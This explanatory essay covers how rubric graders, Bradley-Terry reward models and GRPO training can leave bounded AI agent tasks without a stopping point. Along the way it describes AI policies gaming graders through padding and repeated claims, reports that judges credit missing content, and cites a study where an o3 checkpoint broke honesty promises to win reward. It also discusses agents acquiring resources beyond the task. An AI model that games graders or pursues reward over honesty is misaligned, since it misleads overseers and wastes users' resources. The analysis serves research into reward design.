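# When graders keep rewarding more: reward models, rubrics and the missing stopping point in bounded AI tasks

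## What makes a task bounded, and what does a learned grader change?

AI agents are language models that work in steps, such as searching the web, reading files and running code, to produce a finished product. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high score. For arithmetic or a short factual question, the score can come from an answer key. A good report has no answer key, so developers use a learned grader. This may be a reward model, trained on human or AI comparisons of outputs, or an AI judge, a language model that checks the product against a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. A task is bounded if it is complete once a stated condition holds and further work earns no additional reward. A request for a single report seems bounded, but it remains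 so in training only if the grader doesn't raise the score for further work.

### From request to score

Most office workers would say that an assignment with a fixed scope and definite terms of delivery has an end. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its benchmark for research agents with a request for one report on Japan's elderly consumer market from 2020 to 2050, which fixes the country, age group and period. *SQBench* (Sun, 2026) describes a similar job, a competitive analysis of a technical market, and also specifies the delivery. The agent must save a single report at a fixed place in its workspace, with comparison tables, a trend analysis and source links.

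An episode is one attempt at the assignment, from the request to the final score. The model in training is the policy, a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this setup formally. Each action is a token, a fragment of text. Some strings of tokens call a tool, such as a web search, and the tool's result is added to the text that the policy sees next. The episode ends when the policy marks a string as its answer or reaches the limit of ten turns or about 32,000 tokens. Every reward before the last step is zero. Wan and colleagues trained on questions with short answers, but the market report has the same structure: search, read, search again, write, submit, and receive one number. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes training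 of this kind for a commercial report-writing agent. Some of its tasks had known answers; others were more open-ended, and a reasoning model graded them using rubrics.

Turning a rubric into a number takes only arithmetic. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form, in which the reward is the weighted sum of the criterion scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that always falls between 0 and 1. The judge answers yes or no for each criterion. The reward adds the weights of the desired features that are present to the weights of the undesired features that are absent, then divides by the total weight. Suppose the market report's rubric gives 5 points for a spending estimate that states its assumptions, 3 for an analysis of consumer segments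 and 2 for source links, and has a penalty criterion of weight 2 for presenting the forecast as certain. A report whose only fault is the missing segment analysis scores (5 + 2 + 2) / 12, or 0.75.

Whether 0.75 is good or bad depends on the alternatives. In group-relative training, these come from the policy attempting the same request several times. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines each attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's average; the usual algorithm, GRPO, also divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies this to whole research reports, with half the reward from the rubric and the rest from format, citations and tool use.

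### The reward for further work

The wording of the request affects this calculation only through the grader. Suppose one grader gives a reward of 1 if the market report contains a sound estimate, a segment analysis and working links, and 0 otherwise. Another adds a little reward for every additional demand scenario. Both grade the same report, written for the same request. Under the first grader the task is bounded, because after a certain amount of work nothing more raises the reward. Under the second the objective is open-ended, because some further work always raises the reward. A task can be open-ended even if its score has a maximum, since the score can keep rising towards that maximum without ever reaching it.

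*CompareDR* combines both ways of grading. It applies an average of 27.5 criteria per task. About seven in ten are requirements for a single report, such as stating which population a spending estimate covers. The rest guide comparisons between two reports. In the Japanese example, one report models total demand under three scenarios and the other divides older people by age, income and living arrangement. Both may meet the task, but Wu and colleagues still rank them, which is sensible when a reader has to choose between them. If the comparative criteria were used as a training reward, though, an adequate report could still gain from adding the other report's analysis, because comparisons record which report is better, not whether either is good enough.

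A task graded by an AI judge can still have a stopping point. Wan and colleagues tested their agents by having a language model mark short answers right or wrong against a known answer, so a right answer could not score any higher. *SQBench* gives an AI judge 80% of the weight in its competitive-analysis task, but it defines full completion as a score of 1 and lists excessive retrieval among the risks that can lose points. Across the benchmark, 2,348 results met every functional requirement. Of these, 113 failed the stricter pass standard, and 92 of those 113 had triggered the penalty for inefficiency or misuse of resources.

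Trainers still have a good reason to prefer finer grading. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) tested leading models on 75 prompts with expert rubrics. The strongest model satisfied every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts, and five models did so on fewer than 5%. If training rewarded only perfect responses, every attempt in most groups would score zero, and the policy would have nothing to learn from. Partial credit lets it learn from the differences between imperfect attempts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) introduced rubrics as the core training reward for medicine and science for similar reasons, and *DR Tulu* (2025) extended them to long research reports because training on short, checkable questions did not generalize to such work. Partial credit is useful until a response reaches the level the user needs, but it causes problems if the reward keeps rising beyond that level.

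### The stopping rule

An agent should continue while the expected gain in score from the next step exceeds the cost charged for it, and stop when it no longer does. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this rule for agents that must choose how many tools to load before they begin. The payoff is the tools' value to the task minus a price times their total cost, so one more tool is worth adding if its added value per unit of cost is at least the price. The idea comes from economics, where Weitzman (1979) modelled a searcher who pays to inspect each option.

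*Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) proves that looking only one step ahead is optimal when the value of the next search, once it falls below the cost of searching, always stays below it. Otherwise, a searcher may do well to accept a loss now to reach a better step later. A grader that gives no reward until the whole report is finished creates that situation.

The simple rule works if, for example, the market report's expected score after *n* searches is 1 − 0.9^*n*, a curve invented for illustration. Each search closes a tenth of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so the first adds 0.1, the tenth adds about 0.039, and the gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. An agent perfectly fitted to the reward would then behave as follows.

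| What the reward contains | Searches | Score reached | Reward for one more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 0.8, no price | 16 | 0.815 | 0 |
| Price of 0.01 per search, no pass mark | 22 | 0.902 | 0.0098, against a charge of 0.01 |
| Neither, with a cap of 50 searches | 50 | 0.995 | 0.0005, if the cap allowed it |

Fifteen searches reach only 0.794, so the agent needs a sixteenth to meet the pass mark. A seventeenth leaves the reward unchanged. The rule treats this tie as a stopping point, but training would not discourage an agent from continuing. With a per-search penalty instead, a twenty-third search lowers the reward slightly. With neither the pass mark nor the penalty, the agent keeps searching until it hits whatever cap the developer set.

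The money and time an agent spends matter here only if the reward deducts for them. *SQBench* records the money and time spent on searches but includes neither in its scores. *Agent-R²* (2026) trains an agent to produce deliverable files and computes its reward from those files, reference files and a rubric, with no explicit penalty for tool-call errors. The developers left that penalty out to avoid teaching a preference for particular tools, which is a reasonable aim. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) also bases its reward on a rubric, using the weighted share of criteria met minus penalties for specified faults, and sets a hard limit of 65,536 tokens per response. Such a limit ends an episode but does not lower the reward for using every permitted token.

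Hardly anyone would care about a gain of 0.0005, but gains that small may still matter in group-relative training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. On the invented curve, attempts with 5 and 15 searches score 0.410 and 0.794, while attempts with 30 and 40 searches score 0.958 and 0.985. In both pairs, GRPO gives the longer attempt an advantage of +1. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant described in Lambert's textbook that omits the division, the longer attempt's advantage would fall from 0.19 in the first pair to 0.014 in the second. Real judges are also noisy, and an error of a few hundredths would often reverse the order of the second pair.

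So the pressure probably fades, at a rate that depends on how much the attempts still differ. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation for this under GRPO, in which the average reward climbs in proportion to the spread of scores within a group and levels off at the best score the model could already reach in several tries. With one constant fitted on a single run, the equation predicted the gains of individual reward components across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A pass mark that gives every attempt above it the same reward removes the spread early. Once all attempts at the market report clear 0.8, every advantage is zero and the reward no longer pushes the policy towards longer work.

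### What a policy may learn to do instead of stopping

Overproduction is the mildest result. In the example, the score rises from 0.902 after the 22nd search to 0.995 after the 50th. If the client needed one defensible estimate of demand, the extra searches and the pages written from them are worth nothing to the client, even though the grader rewarded them.

Grader exploitation raises the score through the grader's mistakes or omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues separate cases in which the judge credits a criterion that the text does not meet from cases in which the rubric leaves out something important. A common judging error is to accept half of a compound criterion, as when a report gives a spending estimate without stating the assumptions and still receives the full 5 points. *SQBench* gives an example of a gap in the checks. One model's market report earned full completion because the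 automatic check looked only for source links, but a separate risk assessment then found links that nobody could verify and cut the result to 0.20. This was a test, not a training run, so it shows a weakness that a policy could learn to exploit. Many writers would call such cases "reward hacking", a phrase that *Confusion around the term reward hacking* says covers two things: training that reinforces undesired high-scoring behaviour, and models that cheat on a task as stated to them. Exploitation also overlaps with overproduction, since padding counts as both when a rubric omits concision.

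Resource acquisition means gaining compute, money, access or helpers beyond what the task granted. Borrowing someone's login to a paid market database is acquisition, while running fifty permitted searches only uses resources the agent already has. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to gather the same useful means, raises the question of whether pressure to do more becomes pressure to acquire resources. The action space, the set of actions open to the agent, limits this because training cannot reinforce borrowing logins in a policy that never borrows one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds in a small simulated policy that a trait correlated with reward spreads during training even though the trait is not part of the reward, but that a trait cannot spread if no available action displays it.

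### A reward without an end and a model without a limit

All this concerns the reward, a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the policy. It does not follow that the trained model pursues reward, or pursues any goal without limit. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argued against the assumption that capable policies will pursue reward. Turner counts a policy as a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Reward strengthens whatever produced the behaviour that earned it, which may be only a habit of searching for a long time.

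Suppose the policy in the example trained under the cap of 50 and now always uses all 50 searches. It may have learned to search 50 times and then write, to cover every subtopic it can think of, or to push the judge's score as high as possible. Mallen and Shlegeris argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that quite different motivations can produce behaviour that fits the training reward equally well. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that these motivations can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. Raising the cap to 500 would separate the three possibilities, because a policy that had learned a fixed number of searches would still stop at 50, one seeking coverage would stop when it ran out of subtopics, and one seeking a higher score would keep going.

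There is evidence that something like the score-seeker can arise. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They fine-tuned copies on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues tested honesty and coding style, not length or search, so applying their results to the market report is a guess. If the guess is right, such a model would keep searching for as long as it believed the grader rewarded more, and would stop at sixteen if it believed that the pass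 mark applied and that continuing had any disadvantage.

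## Why can a reward learned from comparisons not say "good enough"?

A pass mark of 0.8 is meaningful only on a scale with a fixed reference point. A rubric has one because the people who write it decide what earns full marks. A reward model learns its scale from people or AI judges who picked the better of two responses, and those choices don't show whether either response was good enough.

### How comparisons become scores

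Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that sports statisticians use to rank teams. Each response has a score. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, the probability that a judge prefers A is

exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge has a 50% chance of preferring either of two responses with equal scores. If one response leads by 1 point, the chance that the judge prefers it is 73%, and with a lead of 3 points it is 95%. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give assumptions that lead to this formula: every response has a fixed true score, each judge adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between biases follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve.

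Developers train the reward model on many pairs of responses, each labeled with the judges' choice. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice, or log(1 + exp(rejected score − chosen score)). The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 0.13 when it scores 2 points higher. If judges always chose the same response, widening the gap between the scores would always lower the loss. If they choose it 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.

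Both formulas use only the difference between the two scores, so market reports with scores of 1 and 2 give the same 73% and the same loss as reports with scores of 101 and 102. If a developer added 100 to every score, no number of comparisons would reveal the change. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural network trained this way approaches the true scores as comparisons accumulate, but only up to an additive constant. If judges compare only responses to the same request, the constant can differ between requests, so a market report and a spreadsheet that both score 3 may not be equally good. Comparing responses to different requests, which Sun and colleagues favour for other reasons, would fix these constants relative to one another but still leave one shared constant undetermined.

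A reward learned from comparisons can't represent "good enough" because the judge has to pick one output and can't answer "either will do". Whatever the judge uses as a tie-breaker then becomes part of the reward. Suppose a client would happily accept either of two market reports, but a judge who has to pick one takes the version with an extra demand scenario 73% of the time. The reward model learns a gap of one point between the reports. It would learn the same gap if both reports were useless and the extra scenario made one slightly less so.

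The formula also has no highest score. A report that beats the previous best 73% of the time scores one point higher, and a later report can beat that one by the same margin. Whether scores keep rising depends on the judges. If they split evenly between a report based on 22 searches and one based on 50, the extra 28 searches add nothing to the score. Scores can therefore level off, but only when judges stop preferring one report to another, which may be well past the point where the client's needs are met.

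An unknown constant rules out a pass mark but doesn't affect a stopping rule based on prices, because that rule uses only the gain from the next step, and the constant cancels out of every gain. However, one point of gain is a fixed change in the odds of winning a comparison and has no set value in money or usefulness. Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model used to pick the best response only needs to put responses in the right order. Under that weaker standard, scores of 1, 2 and 3 are as good as 1, 10 and 11, so even the size of a gain is arbitrary.

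### Training removes the level again

Even if a grader's scores have a meaningful level, as a rubric's do, group-relative training discards it, because GRPO measures each attempt only against the rest of its group. Three attempts at the market report that score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of about 0.082, so their advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Three attempts that score 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 get the same advantages, because their mean is 0.97 and their standard deviation is about 0.0082.

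The same happens if a developer adds a constant to all the rewards in a group or multiplies them by a positive number. Subtracting the mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this property in a method that ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. They grade every attempt in a group on the same remaining criteria, and prove that dividing the scores by the total weight then has no effect on training. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would keep the multiplier but still remove the constant.

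An attempt that scores 0.40 is the best in the first group, so training makes it more likely, but it would be by far the worst in the second. The standard rises as the policy improves, and the algorithm treats the best of three poor reports the same as the best of three excellent ones.

Ties are the exception. If all three attempts score 0.97, the push disappears, just as it does when they all clear a pass mark. (The standard deviation is then also zero, so programmers commonly add a tiny constant to the divisor.) How often ties happen depends on the grader. A rubric of yes-or-no criteria has a limited number of possible scores, so several good reports can easily share one. A reward model outputs a decimal number that nearly always differs a little between two texts. Unless the developer rounds or caps it, an exact tie is unlikely, however good the reports are.

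### When judges prefer less

None of this makes the reward favour length. Suppose judges prefer a 20-page market report to either a 5-page or a 60-page one. The 20-page report then gets the highest Bradley–Terry score of the three, so a policy that maximizes the score will not write 60 pages. Judges in practice often prefer longer answers, but that preference does not follow from the formula. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) makes the corresponding theoretical point that Bradley–Terry scores can represent a systematic preference for concise answers.

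Comparisons can produce a reward that peaks at a certain length, so they don't guarantee that more work earns a higher reward. But they can't show that a report of that length is sufficient. The peak at 20 pages reflects a preference, and among 20-page reports the one with the better analysis still scores higher, whether or not anyone needs the improvement.

### Judges with limited attention

Xing studies what can be learned from comparisons when judges do not examine everything. The lead *a* − *b* in the Bradley–Terry formula is the logarithm of the odds that a judge chooses A. In Xing's model, these log-odds equal a default plus attention multiplied by the difference in quality. The default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. Attention cannot be negative, and the difference in quality is the one the judge would find after careful study.

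The choices do not show the separate values of quality, attention and default. Suppose judges choose a 60-page market report over a 20-page one 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of 1. The long report could be better by 1, with judges who have an attention of 1 and no default. The reports could also be equally good, with judges who have a default of 1 in favour of long ones. Or the long report may be worse by 1, with an attention of 0.5 and a default of 1.5, since 1.5 − 0.5 is also 1. Xing proves that some set of defaults can reproduce the observed choices for any assumed qualities and any levels of attention. More comparisons of the same kind would not rule out any of the three explanations, and in two of them the extra 40 pages add no value.

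Uneven attention can also put responses in the wrong order. In an example from Xing, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The majority is right about every pair, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B above A, because B's large win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. No set of scores can fit all three results exactly, because the log-odds would have to add up to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A.

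Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Loops made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulated votes with no true loops, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.008). Using a single score per model still lost only about 0.003 bits per comparison. The result is fair evidence that a single score is imperfect, but only weak evidence that limited attention is the cause, because the votes came from many people asking different questions, and mixing such votes can create loops by itself.

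A 50–50 vote between two reports may mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way the judges missed. Bradley–Terry fitting gives them nearly equal scores in both cases. If judges rarely check whether a source supports a forecast, the reward can stop rising for source checking while it still rises for more visible additions, such as tables and extra sections. The policy then has a reason to stop checking sources too early, but no reason to stop adding tables and sections. Correcting this with more labels is inefficient, even when the judges' attention is known and they favor neither response by default. Xing shows that the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so judges who are half as attentive have to supply roughly four times as many.

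### Labels that would supply a zero

Letting judges declare ties helps to locate a plateau. If judges call the 22-search and 50-search reports equal, a developer has some reason to stop paying for the extra searches. But judges can also call two unacceptable reports equal, so a tie doesn't show that either is good enough. People who analyse comparisons often discard ties. Xing, for example, excluded them from the Chatbot Arena analysis, where they were 31% of the votes. Others commonly count a tie as half a win for each side, which makes a confident verdict of "equal" look the same as an even split between judges who disagree.

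Absolute ratings do fix a level. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that scores learned from comparisons make it hard to set a trusted threshold for acceptance. Its method trains a reward model to give each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and labels some of the comparison data "good", "normal" or "bad" to show which part of the scale a response belongs in. Across four model sizes, adding these labels changed average accuracy on ranking tests by between −0.3 and +0.7 percentage points, so the model ranked responses about as well as before. Yet the training also pushes scores towards the ends of each range to keep preferred and rejected responses apart. A policy trained on the resulting score could still earn more reward by improving a report that was already good.

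A fixed reference response gives the score a meaningful zero. Suppose a client has already accepted one market report. A developer can set that report's score to zero and have judges compare new reports with it, so that a positive score means judges prefer the new report more often than not. How useful this zero is depends on the reference, and each request needs its own. An excellent reference would put zero far above what the client needs.

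The most direct label is the client's answer to "would you accept this as delivered?" It fits into the Bradley–Terry formula as a comparison with an imaginary report exactly at the client's threshold. If a report has score *r* and the threshold is *t*, the probability of acceptance is 1 / (1 + exp(*t* − *r*)). Setting *t* to zero fixes the zero point of the scale, so adding 100 to every score would now wrongly predict that clients accept almost every report. Clients have limited attention, though, and may accept a report whose faults they haven't noticed.

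Even when the score has a zero point, it keeps rising above it. The developer has to decide to stop rewarding further increases there, for example by transforming the reward so that it levels off. The extra labels make that decision possible by showing where the zero point is.

### Professional work judged head to head

The best-known benchmark of this kind for office work is GDPval, which a team at OpenAI built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks, each with a request and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal document. A task takes an expert about seven hours. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked several unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. In October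 2025, the experts judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model then tested, to be as good as the human professional's or better.

GDPval compares a model's work with a human professional's deliverable, which gives its results a zero point. A model that wins half the time is level with the professional. But winning is different from being acceptable, because a deliverable that loses to an expert's may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues come closer to measuring acceptance in their cost estimates, where an expert reviews a model's output, tries again if it is unsatisfactory, and eventually does the job by hand. The expert has to decide whether the output is good enough, and can stop once it is.

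Patwardhan and colleagues list having no "upper limit" among GDPval's advantages, because OpenAI can replace the human baseline with ever stronger models and keep measuring progress. This is useful in a test, but in a training reward it would remove the stopping point that a fixed baseline provides. Against a fixed opponent, a policy with a lead of 5 points on the Bradley–Terry scale already wins 99.3% of comparisons, and another point of quality adds only 0.4 percentage points. If the developer then substitutes an opponent as good as the policy, the win rate drops to 50% and another point of quality adds 23 percentage points. Patwardhan and colleagues use the comparisons to test models, but they also trained an AI grader that imitates the experts' choices and is cheap enough to use in training. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between the humans.

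In these comparisons, more reasoning improved the results of both OpenAI models tested at several effort levels. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files rigorously, view them as images and avoid excess verbosity raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Since the prompt asked for more checking but fewer words, the experts cannot simply have preferred longer work.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs its own version on the 220 public tasks. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model has up to 250 turns to produce its files. One of three AI judges then compares two models' submissions without knowing which model made which. The firm counts ties as half-wins and fits a form of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. It reports the resulting scores as Elo ratings, the scale used in chess.

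Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives these leaders as of late November 2026:

| Model | Rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 9 points means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the order of these three is uncertain. Artificial Analysis fixes the level of the ratings by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to 1600. If it had chosen 600, Claude Opus 5.5 would be at 866 and every predicted win rate would be the same. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) used a different anchor, setting human performance to 1000. That gave readers a rough idea of how a model compared with a professional, which ratings anchored to another AI model don't provide.

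In a sister benchmark, AA-Briefcase, AI judges mark each submission against pass-or-fail checks, and Artificial Analysis converts these absolute results into simulated head-to-head matches. Two submissions that pass every check should tie in those matches. But the judges also compare submissions directly, including on which deliverable is "more thorough, analytically rigorous, and well-supported". A submission that passes every check can still lose on that question to one that goes further.

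A September 2026 case shows why the missing level matters when an agent stops early. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the firm's overall index and by about 90 points on AA-Briefcase. But it fell by about 45 points on the GDPval tasks, enough for the older model to win roughly 56% of comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45 and two leading Claude models took 60. This is only a correlation, and Astra's weaker presentation, which cost it points on AA-Briefcase, may account for some of the drop. If the shorter runs caused the drop, Astra may have quit too soon, or it may have finished adequate work and lost to models that kept refining theirs. The ratings would be the same in both cases, but asking the experts whether they would accept Astra's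 files could distinguish them.

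## Does a rubric with a maximum score give the task an end?

Unlike a reward learned from comparisons, a rubric has a maximum score. In the usual formula, given in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the reward is the weighted share of criteria the judge marks as met, so it can't exceed 1. If a market report is certain to meet every criterion, another search or table can't raise its reward, so the task is bounded.

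Rubric scores reach this ceiling in practice. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open language model, Qwen3-8B, and examined 32,653 groups of eight responses to the same prompt. In 24.5% of the groups, all eight responses got the same score, so group-relative training had nothing to reinforce. The tied score was nearly always high, at 0.8 or above in 95.5% of these groups. In the other three quarters of the groups, the scores differed, so training still favoured some responses over others.

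A policy that reached the maximum score and stayed there would have finished its task. Policies rarely reach and hold that score, because some criteria stay unmet, responses can still score higher on graded scales, judges' scores are uncertain, and some training methods rewrite the rubric as the policy improves.

### Unmet criteria and graded scales

A report gets a perfect score only if it meets every criterion. If it meets each of 20 criteria with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time. With 30 criteria, this falls to 21%. *Rubrics as Rewards* uses 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and the medical, writing and dialogue rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) have 27 to 32.

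The criteria that stay unmet are often the difficult ones. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a short training run on instruction-following prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each. Criteria for style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. A few points may be impossible to earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has a model reorganize medical rubrics, and warns it in the instructions that some items may reward mutually exclusive answers. A response that takes one position can't honestly satisfy both items, so its real maximum score is below 1.

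Policies also lose marks on criteria they seem to have mastered. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, trained a model to write video scripts and found criteria on which all eight scripts for a request had earned full marks. At the end of the first pass through the training data, they sampled eight new scripts for each of the same requests. All eight earned full marks on those criteria in only 56% of cases, rising to 66% at the end of training. Whenever one script falls short, the scores differ again and the training pressure returns.

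Graded scales leave room for a higher score even when a criterion is broadly met. The judge in *DR Tulu* gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) it can award any amount up to the criterion's weight. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have a judge rate every item from 1 to 10 and train report-writing agents on the weighted average. If a 1 counts as 0, a 10 counts as 1 and all items have equal weight, a report with an 8 on all 20 items scores 0.78. Raising one item to a 9 adds about 0.006. A yes-or-no judge might already have passed that item, in which case the improvement would earn nothing.

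Some trainers deliberately magnify differences between scores near the maximum. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that, under one common measure of text similarity, responses with one mistake and with ten mistakes can both score above 0.9. It normalizes such scores before combining them, so that the difference affects the ranking. This is sensible if nine extra mistakes matter to the user, but it also keeps rewarding improvements to work that is already close to perfect.

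### Why an unsure judge makes repetition pay

The ceiling argument assumes that a report is certain to meet every criterion, but an agent can seldom be certain what a judge will accept. Suppose the market report states the assumptions behind its spending estimate once, and the judge gives credit for this with probability 0.7. The agent then restates them in the summary. If either statement is enough to earn the credit, and the two count as independent tries, the chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91. On a rubric of 20 equally weighted items, the extra 0.21 adds about 0.01 to the expected score.

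| Times the report states the point | Chance of passing | Added to the expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.0350 |
| 2 | 0.910 | 0.0105 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.0032 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 0.0009 |

As in the earlier search example, the gains never quite reach zero, so without a penalty the agent would keep repeating itself even though the score can't exceed 1. A penalty of 0.01 per statement would stop it after the second statement. If all 20 points had the same 0.7 chance, stating each twice would raise the expected score from 0.70 to 0.91 but give the client almost nothing new.

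Assuming independence probably overstates the benefit of the second statement. Let ρ be the correlation between the two verdicts, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. The second statement then raises the chance of passing by 0.21 × (1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5 it adds about 0.005 to the expected score, half as much as before, and at 1 it adds nothing. A judge that rejects the first statement because it has misread the criterion will probably reject the second as well, but a judge that overlooked a sentence on page 14 may notice the same point in the summary. Varied repetition, such as a table, a worked example and a closing summary, should therefore raise the score more than copying the same sentence. The size of the gain depends on the correlation for the particular judge, which a developer would have to measure.

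Clearer criteria help too. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* warns that ambiguous wording makes the judge's decisions noisy, and recommends that each criterion test the smallest meaningful unit. If better wording raised a single statement's chance of passing from 0.7 to 0.95, a second independent statement would add only 0.0024 to the expected score.

A criterion for concision can penalize repetition, but only to a limited extent. If it is one of the 20 equally weighted items, repeating a point no longer raises the expected score once it increases the chance of failing the concision criterion by more than 21 percentage points. But after the report has failed that criterion, further repetition doesn't lose any more points, because a yes-or-no criterion can take away its point only once.

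Judges also give credit for content that is missing. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with one of two small OpenAI models as the judge. The training reward rose while scores from a separate panel of judges fell, and stronger judges repeatedly found that the training judge had credited content the responses left out. With this kind of error, a response can earn credit for a point without repeating it or even making it, so a score near 1 may not show that the work is complete.

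### Rubrics that change as the policy improves

Once every sampled response meets a criterion, it no longer affects group-relative training, so someone who wants the policy to keep improving has a reason to replace that criterion. *DR Tulu* does this with a method called reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics. Before training, a language model searches the web and writes some permanent criteria for each question. During training, it reads the policy's latest reports and writes further criteria for their strengths and weaknesses. The method drops any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, and keeps those on which they differ most. Without the evolving criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on.

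Tian and colleagues give the clearest example of a moving ceiling, because their rewards always run from 0 to 1 and only the requirements for a 1 change. When all eight responses earn full marks on a criterion, a language model writes a replacement with the same maximum score, and the judge rescores the same eight responses. In one case, every response to a request for a ghost story had included all the requested elements. Under the replacement criterion, the judge checked whether the story's final revelation explained the earlier clues. One response kept full marks, while another got zero because it called the ghost a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

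The best version of the method, which aimed new criteria at flaws in the scripts, made such replacements in 3,336 cases, about 31% of the times a request came up in training. In 80% of these cases, at least one script then fell short of full marks, though none of the scripts had changed. The policy later learned to meet some of the new criteria. Of 846 that had opened a gap and came up again unchanged, 207 were fully met by all eight scripts on the second pass. Training covered each request only about twice, so the experiment shows the standard for full marks moving once or twice, but can't show whether it would keep moving indefinitely.

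Chen and colleagues train one model as both the policy and the rubric writer, alternating between the two roles. When ties at high scores become common, policy training pauses and the model learns to write rubrics that better separate saved pairs of responses. Policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second, which suggests that the policy was reaching the ceiling sooner. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the policy and the rubric writer as adversaries, and contrasts this with expert-written rubrics that stay the same as the policy improves.

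These methods can produce better work. On twelve fixed measures of script quality, Tian and colleagues' method scored 75.8 out of 100, against 72.0 for training on unchanging rubrics. Human raters preferred its scripts in 38 of 60 pairs and the alternative in 13. But these methods add a criterion because it separates the current attempts, whether or not the user needs what it measures. A rubric updated this way behaves much like a reward learned from comparisons, since the best of several adequate reports can always earn more than the others.

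A changing rubric doesn't have to require more material. *DR Tulu* also writes criteria against bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve citation scores, and a new criterion could penalize padding. Such a criterion would work only while some reports were less padded than others, because *DR Tulu* drops an added criterion that every report fails. Tian and colleagues instead keep criteria on which all scripts do badly, so a criterion against a shared fault stays in the rubric until some script avoids that fault.

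### How easy criteria make up for a missed one

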